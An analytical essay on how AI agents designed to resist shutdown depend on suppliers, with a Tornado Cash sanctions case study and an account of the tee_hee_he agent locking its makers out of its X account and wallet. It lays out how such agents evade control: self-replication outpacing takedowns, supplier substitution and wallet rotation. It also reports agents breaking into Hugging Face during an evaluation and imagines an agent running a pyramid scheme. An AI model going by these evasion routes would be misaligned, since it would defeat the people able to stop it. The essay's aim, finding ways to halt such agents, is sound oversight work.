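# Practical chokepoints for stopping AI agents designed to be unstoppable

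## What an agent needs in order to keep running

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on a computer, usually with a large language model choosing the actions. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software called the harness sends the model a description of the situation, reads the model's chosen action, carries it out with a tool (a browser, a script, a payment service), and includes the result in the next request. An agent that trades tokens or runs a social media account may repeat this loop thousands of times.

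Most agents are easy to stop. Whoever runs the agent can end the process or stop paying for it. Hu, Liu and Rong note in *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) that the company behind the model can also stop it immediately by banning the account, because every turn of the agent's loop calls the model. Since 2024, a number of developers have tried to remove these controls. Their agents hold their own money, run on hardware that nobody can log in to, and have no command for recalling them. The developers and founders Hu and colleagues interviewed gave reasons such as privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership.

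An agent designed to be unstoppable still has to get its model, computing time and money from somewhere. A supplier that can halt or hamper the agent by refusing service is a chokepoint. An agent's dependency stack is the full list of outside services, machines and people it needs, and how hard the agent is to stop depends on what is on that list.

### How an agent keeps a secret from its maker

Banks hold ordinary money, and they can inspect a payment, refuse it or freeze the account. Cryptocurrency works without a bank. The holder's software generates a pair of linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The public key yields an address, and the network's computers accept any transfer from that address signed with the secret key. The holder doesn't have to give a name. According to Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New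 Vectors*, the key pair is the only requirement for having an address, so a program can have one as easily as a person. A self-held wallet is an account whose holder keeps the secret key, with no company in between.

Companies can still restrict how an agent uses cryptocurrency. An off-ramp, usually an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, can refuse a customer. Much of what agents spend is stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, reports that payments through x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents per request, are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. The companies Circle and Tether issue the best-known stablecoins, and the tokens' code includes a freeze function that lets the issuer stop a given address from moving them. Issuers can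 therefore freeze the tokens in a blockchain account, as Marino and Juels acknowledge, although they are right that nobody can ever freeze the account itself.

A wallet alone does not make an agent independent of its developer, because whoever runs a program can normally read its memory and copy out the wallet's key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by running the program in a sealed area of a processor, whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The developer loads the agent's code into the sealed area, the processor encrypts that part of the memory, and the code generates its wallet key there, so no person ever sees it. Outsiders can use remote attestation to check which code was loaded. The hardware signs a report containing a hash (a short fingerprint) of that code, and anyone can compare it with the hash of the published code. If the published code has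 no instruction for revealing the key or obeying its author, the author can no more take the key or command the agent than anyone else can. The sealed area can also hold the agent's passwords.

The sealed machines that cloud companies rent out are less secure in practice than on paper. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025) examined those offered by the major cloud companies and found that all of these companies keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also intervene in the attestation. An agent on such a machine may well be able to keep its secrets from its maker, but its ability to keep them from the cloud company depends partly on that company.

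### Locked, but not always on

Computer security separates three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot change the data or the program) and availability (the program keeps running). By design, a TEE provides confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

Eisoldt and colleagues exclude threats to availability because the cloud provider can, by design, stop a trusted execution environment (TEE) at any time. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that, in Intel's version of the technology, whoever runs the host machine controls all the computing resources that the sealed part uses. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) still assumes that the host can pause or end the sealed machine at will. This is unlikely to change, since somebody has to supply the processor time and electricity.

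Even if no one can log in, someone may still be able to stop the agent. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, state that not even the deployer can unilaterally terminate the agents of Spore.fun, a platform where agents run in TEEs, issue tokens and spawn new agents. That may be true of a deployer who neither owns the machine nor controls the account that rents it, but the machine's owner can still cut the power.

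Thousands of computers keep the same blockchain record and no single one of them can end it, so a smart contract (a program stored on the chain) keeps working for anyone who calls it. When the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, nobody could switch the software off. But an agent's language model needs far more computation than a blockchain offers, so it runs on particular machines that belong to particular owners.

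*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard dated 2035, makes one of the strongest cases for unstoppability. In it, an agent on a blockchain stops only when it runs out of money, and anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, restarts it. The idea has some merit, because cutting the power leaves the agent's money at its address, and another machine can resume from a sealed copy of its state if one exists elsewhere. But the paper also describes control moving to the agent's boundary with the outside world, and the examples it gives are all chokepoints: websites delist the agent, stablecoin issuers freeze its tokens, and the services that feed outside data to smart contracts refuse its requests.

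### What "unstoppable" covers

Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as those that cannot be shut down. Such agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them. Someone may release such an agent on purpose, or an agent meant for ordinary service may escape its sandbox (the closed environment that should contain it) and copy itself. Taken literally, the definition may not fit any agent now running, so it is safer to read "unstoppable" as the designers' aim. The survey lists as an open research question who could detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene.

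The survey also distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy", a word AI researchers and blockchain developers use differently. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A good coding assistant has a lot of intelligence autonomy but no execution autonomy, because an administrator can switch off its server. A simple smart contract has execution autonomy even though it has no intelligence. Giving an agent a wallet automates its payments, so a person doesn't have to approve each one, but adds neither kind of autonomy. A company can arrange the same automation through conventional financial services.

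### The suppliers

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) sorts decentralised AI into six layers: model weights, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership. A slightly different list works better for stopping an agent that is already running, because its training is finished and its harness, once copied, is only a set of files. The agent still needs a model to call, a machine to run on, money, accounts for reaching people, a name so that others can find it, and storage so that a replacement can load its files.

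| Function | Usual supplier | Supplier that is harder to lean on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs a hosted model that the agent reaches over the internet with a revocable key | Anyone with suitable hardware, running an open-weight model (one with published parameters) such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen |
| Machine | A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services | The operator's own hardware, or a decentralised compute market such as Akash or io.net, where many independent owners rent out machines, usually for cryptocurrency |
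| Money | The operator's budget, a bank, or an exchange that holds the keys | A self-held wallet, filled by income in cryptocurrency |
| Accounts and audience | A social network such as X, an email provider, a freelance marketplace such as Upwork | Decentralised social networks, or direct dealings through smart contracts |
| Name and storage | A domain registrar, a web host, a code repository | Name registries on a blockchain, decentralised storage |

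An agent that switches to an option in the right-hand column still needs a supplier, but a different one. If it replaces a hosted model with an open-weight one, it no longer depends on the model company, but it now needs a machine powerful enough to run the model. The computing power required keeps falling. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model of 27 billion parameters.

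Almost all of the thirty prominent agents documented in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The exceptions are mainly agents from Chinese developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes this concentration as a source of potential systemic choke points. That seems right for the products in the index, but the selection criteria included having a developer worth more than a billion dollars. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose maker chose suppliers for their reluctance to cut anyone off.

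### Four levels of self-sufficiency

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this stack an agent can maintain by itself. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and spending resources without ongoing human participation, and can move or copy itself so that shutdown by any single actor becomes difficult in practice. This is a weaker condition than "cannot be shut down", and a more useful one, because it leaves open that several suppliers acting together might be able to stop the agent.

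They describe four levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools but lives on a sponsor's accounts, machines and payment methods, and revoking the credentials ends it. At Level 2 the agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. The terms on the right are the costs of model calls (C_inf), external tools and interfaces (C_tool), rented computing and storage (C_cloud), blockchain transaction fees (C_tx), and failed attempts that use up paid calls (C_retry).

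Qu and colleagues cite one model maker that puts the running cost of its system at about a dollar an hour, and one agent that earned about $200 in a week from some two thousand blog posts. An agent with that cost and income, running round the clock, would spend about $168 a week and have about $32 left for anything the hourly figure leaves out. OpenLife, an experiment with six agents that had to pay their own costs, tested this need to cover costs directly. Because of this need, a refusal to serve an agent can work without being total. A ban that only drives away customers, or a switch to a more expensive host, can push an agent's costs above its income.

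A Level 2 agent is still tied to one host or one account, and when the host shuts it down its bank balance is no help. At Level 3 the agent can rent new machines, pass on its keys and memory, and resume there, so that what persists is a lineage of copies. The condition is a race between two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

New working copies have to start faster than others can take them down. At Level 4, the agent can also change its strategy, tools and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones, so that it can adapt when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income.

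An agent can copy itself faster than its copies are removed and still die out. Suppose that each copy starts an average of two new ones a month and that suppliers remove each copy at an average rate of one a month, all independently. The expected number of copies grows, but a lineage that begins with a single copy still has a 1/2 probability of dying out, because the first copy may be removed before it has multiplied enough. With ten copies at the start, the probability falls to (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. A bigger problem is that comparing the rates assumes copies are removed one at a time. If they all call the same model with the same key, or all pay from one wallet, a single refusal stops them all, however fast they were spreading.

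Allen and colleagues judge that current systems cannot yet replicate onto outside infrastructure, with identity checks a particular obstacle, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can do so without human help. Systems that can replicate may still not try to outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Dean W. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* that these agents neither copied their weights nor tried to get replacement computing power, as a system set on surviving shutdown would be expected to do. Ball calls them rogue but not sovereign, and expects sovereign agents to appear eventually.

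Qu and colleagues think cloud companies, platforms and governments cannot simply prevent agents designed to be unstoppable. Central control, they write, "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread over several providers and countries, and a wallet reduces its reliance on any one sponsor. As a claim about what is possible, this is nearly irrefutable, since one surviving agent would prove it however many others failed. It becomes testable once someone specifies an agent, a function and a period of time. The claim would be weakened if agents that lost a supplier generally failed to come back, or came back only when a person stepped in. It would also be weakened if the supposed substitutes depended on the same company further up the supply chain, or if no substitute supplier was willing to provide some necessary function. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign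 agents do not exist yet, and that most of the partial ones depend on a single source of income, typically a meme coin.

Limiting the number of these agents is worthwhile even if some keep running, and a control that leaves ten instead of ten thousand would achieve most of a regulator's aim. The paper counters that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal at first but had lasting effects.

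### Five tests for a chokepoint

In theory, any supplier in the stack can be a chokepoint. In practice, that depends on whether the supplier can identify the agent, is willing to cut it off and can do so quickly, whether the agent can switch to another supplier, and what side effects the cutoff would have.

To refuse service to an agent, a supplier must be able to identify it, and must then be willing and able to act. The host of a TEE sees only a customer account and some encrypted memory, and a stablecoin issuer sees only an address with no name attached. Marino and Juels add that it may be hard to tell an agent's transactions from a person's. Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible party, from an incapacitation gap, where the responsible party is known but cannot alter the running system. Circle can freeze its own token, for example, but the developer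 of an unchangeable smart contract cannot alter it even under a court order.

Slow responses also help an agent keep running. Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer, so if a freeze comes an hour late, the wallet may already be empty. A takedown that needs a week of paperwork gives the agent a week to make new copies.

Substitution is about what the agent could use instead and how good it is. A weaker model might keep the agent running but leave it earning less than it spends, in which case the substitute only delays the point when the agent runs out of money. Side effects are harms to other people, such as the other customers of a blocked server or innocent holders of a token that the issuer froze by mistake. They also reduce a supplier's willingness to act, since a supplier that expects to hurt a thousand paying customers will hesitate.

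### From single refusals to a stop

A short calculation combines most of these factors. For each necessary function i and each supplier j that the agent could use for it, p_ij is the probability that the supplier cuts the agent off within a chosen period, such as a month. Identification, willingness and speed determine p_ij. If a supplier spots the agent half the time, acts on half of what it spots and is quick enough in four cases out of five, then p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Substitution determines how many suppliers there are for each function. Side effects are a consequence of trying to cut the agent off and have no separate term in the formula.

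A function fails only when all of its suppliers refuse. If the refusals are independent of one another, the probability of this is the product Π_j p_ij, where Π means "multiply together". The agent keeps running only if every function survives, which has probability Π_i(1 − Π_j p_ij). Hence

P(stop) = 1 − Π_i(1 − Π_j p_ij)

A stop, in other words, requires cutting every substitute for at least one necessary function.

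Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent uses one hosted model and its provider would cut it off with probability 0.9. Considering only the agent's access to a model, P(stop) = 0.9. Now suppose the agent also has a fallback, such as an open-weight model on a rented machine, whose supplier would cut it off with probability 0.2. The agent stops only if both suppliers cut it off. If they decide independently, P(stop) falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, even though the first provider is as strict as before.

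The probability of stopping the agent rises when it needs other functions too. If it also depends on one particular host for its harness, and that host would switch it off with probability 0.5, then P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.18)(1 − 0.5) = 0.59. Anyone trying to stop an agent should therefore look for the function with the fewest good alternatives, which may not be the one with the strictest supplier.

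The assumption that refusals are independent is convenient but often false. Refusals can come in clusters. One sanctions listing can bind many suppliers on the same day, every exchange can look for a wallet once its address is published, two model services may resell the same underlying model, and freezing a wallet leaves all the bills unpaid together. But one refusal can also make the next less likely. The first refusal warns the operator, and as Hu and Rong observe, someone can move an agent under pressure from a central cloud to private hardware or a decentralised market. The agent then depends on the suppliers least inclined to refuse it.

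If the two model suppliers refuse independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1 up to 0.2, the smaller of the two probabilities. Getting the suppliers to act on the same occasions would therefore add at most 0.02. Raising the fallback supplier's own 0.2 would help more, for instance by telling that supplier whom to look for. If each supplier had a 0.5 chance of refusing, independence would give 0.25, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so coordinating them would matter a great deal.

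An agent can also use some functions to restore others. If it loses its machine, it can rent another as long as its money and stored files survive, and if it runs out of money, it can start again after a donation. So a figure for P(stop) means little without a time period. A host that can almost certainly stop an agent for an hour may have very little chance of keeping it stopped for a year.

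## Tornado Cash: sanctions against software nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is the best natural experiment so far in stopping software that has no off switch. It is a set of smart contracts, used mostly on the Ethereum blockchain, that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It is not an agent and makes no decisions. It has run since 2019, and its developers gave up the power to change it in 2020. In August 2022 the United States government tried to cut it off from everyone under American jurisdiction. Every deposit and withdrawal is public, so researchers could measure the effect week by week.

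### A pool with no administrator

Anyone who knows an Ethereum address can see every payment to and from it. A mixer hides where money came from by pooling many people's deposits. Tornado Cash keeps a separate pool for each fixed amount, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency), so nobody can recognise a deposit by its size.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how deposits and withdrawals work. The user's software picks a secret number, computes a fingerprint of it, and sends the fingerprint to the pool's contract together with, say, 1 ETH. Later the software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender knows the secret behind one of the recorded fingerprints without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address the user chooses, and no employee approves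 the deposit or the withdrawal.

A pool hides each deposit among the others it holds. If it holds 1,000 deposits, an observer with no other clue has a 1 in 1,000 chance of linking a withdrawal to the right one. If it holds only one, the link is certain. Other clues can give users away even in a large pool. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026) reconstructs a case in which 58 ETH of stolen money entered two pools in thirteen deposits and left after a median wait of about twelve hours, and it still pairs the deposits with the withdrawals.

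Developers often keep some control over a smart contract so they can repair it. According to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Tornado Cash's developers made its contracts unchangeable in 2020 and also published its website's code. After that, nobody, including the developers, could alter or halt the pools without changing Ethereum itself.

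### August 2022, supplier by supplier

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons. The U.S. Treasury (2022) alleged that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. The listing barred Americans from any transaction with Tornado Cash and from supplying it with funds, goods or services. It also named the website and gave the pools' addresses, so every supplier knew from the first day what to block.

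Circle froze some of its stablecoin, USDC, the same day. Forkast's *Circle freezes smart contract addresses linked to blacklisted Tornado Cash* puts the freeze at just over 75,000 USDC, linked to 81 addresses. This covered very little of the money. Ether has no issuer and so no freeze function, and users deposited about $63 million of it in the pools between 9 August and 1 October. Tether said later in August that it would not freeze the addresses unless law enforcement asked it to.

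On 11 August, Roberts (2022) reported in Fortune's crypto newsletter that GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where the developers kept their code, had removed it. GitHub also suspended the accounts of the founders and other contributors. The Treasury's list named no individuals, as the Linux news site LWN points out, so GitHub went beyond what the list specified. LWN also suspects that thousands of copies of the code exist elsewhere. Removing the code from GitHub did not affect the contracts, which were already on the blockchain.

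The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* reports that the project's website and email account went down within days as well. The website mattered more than the code, since ordinary users made their deposits through it. Infura and Alchemy run computers connected to Ethereum, called nodes, and pass on requests from people who don't run their own. The popular wallet MetaMask uses Infura by default. Once the two companies refused requests involving Tornado Cash, people who relied on them had to find another provider or set up their own node. This is easy for an expert, but many casual users probably gave up.

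Some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) shows that Ethermine, the group of Ethereum miners that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals. Other miners continued to process them. That same week, Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers.

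The refusals also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes users and companies who did not know what to do with money still in the pools, or with cryptocurrency that had passed through them. The Treasury published answers on 13 September, five weeks after the listing.

This was a coordinated cut-off, in which many suppliers refuse the same target at about the same time because they respond to the same signal. They did not have to negotiate with one another, because the sanctions list named the target and gave them a legal reason to refuse it. Tornado Cash lost its main website, its largest node providers and its largest miner within days, but a determined user could replace each of them.

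### How far usage fell

Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly averages before and after the listing for all deposits and withdrawals in the ETH pools on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

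The market value of TORN, a token whose holders vote on how the project is run, fell 60% within days. When an attacker seized control of those votes in May 2023, TORN's price fell 40%.

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, which covered only the first weeks after the sanctions, found that daily deposits fell by about 83%. Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses deposited 47,057 ETH, an average of nearly 100 ETH each. Only 75 of them had deposited before the sanctions. The rest may have belonged to new users or to existing users with new addresses, which are free to create.

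Cristodaro and colleagues report a larger fall, of more than 90% within a month, on each of the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains. Both studies put Ethereum activity after the sanctions at a few hundred transactions a week, but they differ on the level before. Cristodaro and colleagues give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 deposits a week. That average cannot be right for the whole period from January 2020 to August 2022, because it would mean over 500,000 deposits, and their own table counts about 202,000 on Ethereum up to June 2025. The New York Fed's 74% is therefore the safer figure.

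The two studies also disagree about the money left in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues find that users rushed to withdraw and that balances then recovered. The average balance after the listing was higher than before in the 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH pools and lower only in the 100 ETH pool, which holds most of the value. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. Here too, their table suggests a smaller loss, because subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025.

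The mixer may have been less useful than before despite its large balance. Some of that money may belong to people who are afraid to withdraw it or have lost their secret number, and when a pool has little traffic, each withdrawal is easier to match to a deposit by its timing. Even so, hundreds of people a week trusted the contracts with their money, and the contracts paid it back.

The sanctions almost certainly caused the initial collapse, since usage fell sharply on all three blockchains in the same week. It is harder to say how much of the long-run fall they caused, because the "before" period includes the 2021 cryptocurrency boom, and Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. They also cannot see where departing users went, so some of the laundering may have moved elsewhere.

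They nonetheless conclude that "signalling alone" can suppress a service like this. The evidence doesn't quite support the word "alone". The website, the node providers and some exchanges refused service, and a developer went to jail in the same week, so the data can't separate people who were scared off from people who could no longer find a way to use the service. The near-identical falls on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon don't settle the question because, as the study notes, big wallets apply the same compliance checks across all these chains.

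### The people who assemble the blocks

A deposit takes effect only when someone puts it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record every 12 seconds. If everyone who makes blocks refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, the contracts would still exist but nobody could use them.

Since September 2022, a randomly chosen validator, called the proposer, has added each block to Ethereum. Most proposers buy a ready-made block from a specialist called a builder, through an intermediary called a relay that hides the contents until the proposer has committed to the purchase. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) reports that over 90% of validators use the software for this market. Builders, relays and proposers can each refuse a transaction.

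Many Ethereum block producers complied with the sanctions. The Block published an early count in *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*, and by 14 October 2022 the share was above half, according to Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that, among blocks sold through relays, the share from relays that promised to follow the sanctions was more than 80% at first and about 45% by the end of March 2023.

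The promises were mostly kept. Only 0.21% of blocks from Flashbots, the largest relay, contained a sanctioned transaction, compared with more than 14% from a relay called Manifold. Sanctioned transactions got through mainly when the Treasury changed its list. Flashbots took two days to add the addresses listed on 8 November 2022, and by 1 May 2023 it had still not added those listed on 1 February.

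For a user, all this refusal meant a wait of a few seconds. Yang and colleagues, in *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022), measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. A simple model shows why. If a fraction c of blocks exclude a transaction and the willing ones arrive at random, the transaction waits for an average of 1/(1 − c) blocks, or

average wait = 12/(1 − c) seconds

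The wait is 24 seconds at c = 0.5, two minutes at 0.9 and twenty minutes at 0.99. Someone laundering stolen money can put up with twenty minutes. Only c = 1 would stop them, so going from 99 to 100 per cent matters more than getting to 99.

The same arithmetic limits what one of the New York Fed study's main findings can prove. Brownworth and colleagues report that the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions rose between September 2022 and December 2023, and infer that there was no system-wide censorship. But if nine builders refuse a transaction and a tenth accepts it, the transaction still gets into a block and the count is the same. The share therefore follows demand, and would reveal refusals only if nearly all builders refused.

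The study's evidence on individual builders is more telling. On 17 August 2023 a federal court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, some after including them for a year. One company, Titan Builder, accounted for nearly all the rest, with 10.6% of blocks. In the study's regression, the share of blocks with such transactions fell by only 0.18 percentage points overall after the ruling, and this result was only weakly statistically significant. Without Titan and a smaller holdout, Faith Builder, the share fell by 0.79 points, so these two builders had offset most of the effect of the others' refusal.

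Brownworth and colleagues call this situation precarious, and a single decision by Titan would indeed have removed the main route. Other routes would have remained, because anyone can become a builder, small builders were still accepting the transactions, and a proposer can always assemble its own block. According to the formula, even a user who depended on Titan alone would have waited less than two minutes on average.

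Proposers hardly reacted to the law. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), which shares two authors with the New York Fed study, reports that none of the top ten changed its practice. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. The paper concludes that the proposers that accepted them acted on principle, since blocks containing these transactions paid fees 15 to 23% lower than other blocks. This argument is weak because an extra transaction usually adds something to a block's fees, even if the total is low, so including it can still be profitable. A company may also accept these transactions because it never checks the sanctions list.

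Validators that excluded sanctioned transactions would have had to go further to cut Tornado Cash off completely. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the Ethereum company Gnosis, pointed out in October 2022 that they could also stop voting for other validators' blocks that contained such transactions. If a majority had done this, they would eventually have produced a chain without those transactions, imposing the exclusion on everyone but risking a split in Ethereum. No one tried this, and none of Ethereum's roughly 7,500 nodes appear to have rejected a block for containing Tornado Cash transactions.

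Ethereum researchers have since worked on making it harder for block builders to refuse transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* discusses designs in which a committee shares control over which transactions go into each block. Under the paper's own scheme, the network would reject blocks from a builder that kept leaving those transactions out. With such a rule, even builders with 90% of the market could not delay a transaction for long.

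### The courts undo the listing

Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury in September 2022, lost in August 2023 and appealed. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury could not switch the contracts off because nobody could change them, and this also put them outside the law it had used. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

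Cristodaro and colleagues see no rebound in transactions or new users on any of the three chains in the three months to 19 June 2025, when their data end. That is a short time, but a mixer is also unusually slow to recover, because a pool with little traffic hides its users badly and so attracts few people.

The criminal cases against the developers outlasted the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. Roman Storm, another developer, stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025, after the delisting. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutions like these may well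 discourage other developers from releasing similar software, but they could not have stopped the pools, because neither man could close them.

### What carries over to an agent

Pressure on suppliers cut the use of Tornado Cash by about three-quarters, but the code kept running. An agent would be more vulnerable to the same pressure, mainly because it has to keep paying its bills. A smart contract costs nothing while idle, and whoever calls it pays the fee for that call, so Tornado Cash can lose most of its users and stay open indefinitely. The agent in the earlier example, with $200 a week in income and $168 in costs, would fall short by $118 every week if it lost three-quarters of its income, and would stop once its savings ran out.

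Ethereum also gives a refused transaction another chance automatically, because another proposer gets a turn every 12 seconds and the transaction stays in the queue for the next builder. An agent normally stays with one host for weeks and has to move if that host refuses to run it. One willing host is enough, just as one willing builder was enough for Tornado Cash. But the builder had to be willing for only one block, while the host has to stay willing for as long as the agent runs, and the police can go to its premises.

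An agent is harder to identify than the Tornado Cash pools. The Treasury could publish the pools' addresses because the pools can never move, but an agent can create a new wallet in seconds and shift its money there. A relay can run three months behind even on a list of fixed addresses, so suppliers will struggle to keep up with addresses that change. An agent that depends on its reputation for income has less freedom to do this, since it would lose its followers or the value of its token if it changed identity.

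A coordinated cut-off also needs a signal that suppliers take seriously. In August 2023, many builders changed their behaviour within two weeks of a court ruling, after a year of sanctions had failed to make them do so, which shows how much legal certainty matters. It is unclear whether American sanctions could reach an agent in the same way after *Van Loon*. The argument that there is no property to block looks weaker for an agent, which holds money in a wallet that it alone controls and runs on a machine that somebody owns.

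The lesson of Tornado Cash applies in full to the contracts an agent leaves behind. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Cutting off the agent's model or machine would not stop the scheme, which would keep taking victims' money for as long as people sent it. Marino and Juels recommend research into kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. The switch has to be in the code before the agent publishes it because, as with Tornado Cash, nobody can add one afterwards.

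## The tee_hee_he experiment: an agent locked away from its makers

Tornado Cash's developers gave up control by making their contracts unchangeable. In October 2024, a small team from the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum company Flashbots, tried to give up control of an AI agent called tee_hee_he. This is harder because an agent needs accounts, and a person usually has to open them and so knows the passwords. The agent had an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and its makers could use neither for its first seven days. Phala, the company whose software sealed the agent off, dates its launch to the afternoon of 29 October.

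### Why the makers wanted proof

Anyone can write posts and claim that an AI wrote them. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, a popular X account whose operator passed on a language model's output. The operator may well have done so faithfully, but followers couldn't check. A promise to forget the password wouldn't have helped, since nobody can prove they have forgotten something.

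Money was also at stake. Truth Terminal's supporters had launched a token that, according to Hu and Rong, reached a peak value of $1 billion. When a token's price depends on what an account posts, anyone who can secretly write the posts can move the price. Phala's timeline shows that someone created a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the makers announced tee_hee_he, and that its total value soon reached $45 million. The makers said they had no connection with any token. Since they couldn't post from the account, they couldn't have used it to promote $TEE, which is a real protection for buyers. But attestation only identifies the code that is running and can't show who created or bought a token, so Phala goes too far in writing that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the agent and the token are unconnected.

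An earlier experiment on the Flashbots forum, *TEE-enabled Social Games*, used the same technology to protect users from a game's organisers. The game needed to post one message from a user's Twitter account, but Twitter's permissions gave the organisers much wider access. Running the game in a TEE let them show that they could not have misused the extra access.

### How the agent took over its accounts

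The wallet was easy to lock because the program could generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there. An X account is harder to lock because someone can get in through the password, an email or phone reset, a browser that is still logged in, or any connected app.

The program dealt with each of these in turn. It ran a web browser inside the TEE and asked the makers for the address and password of a mailbox at Cock.li, an outside email provider. After checking that the mailbox had no recovery option, it replaced the password with one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed the account's password, linked the account to the mailbox, and removed any phone number, connected apps and existing sessions. Finally, it obtained an access token, a credential that let it post through X's programming interface, and began posting every 30 minutes.

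All this ran on Phala's dstack framework, in a sealed virtual machine with no administrator login. According to Nous Research, an administrator could influence the machine only by stopping it.

### What an outsider could check

Right after the password change, the TEE produced its attestation report, called a quote. It contained the usual hash, details of the hardware's configuration, and the name of the X account. Because the published code added the name only after taking over the account, a genuine quote with that name was evidence that the takeover had happened. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that a chain of certificates links the key that signs a quote back to Intel.

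Anyone who trusted Intel could therefore confirm which code was running, but they still had to find out whether that code locked the makers out. *Evidence bundle*, an audit page for another application in a TEE, likewise explains that a computer can check that the running code matches the published code, but someone has to read the code to judge whether it does what its developers claim. The code of tee_hee_he was public, so people could read it. When an agent's code is secret, Allen and colleagues point out, attestation proves only that something ran correctly.

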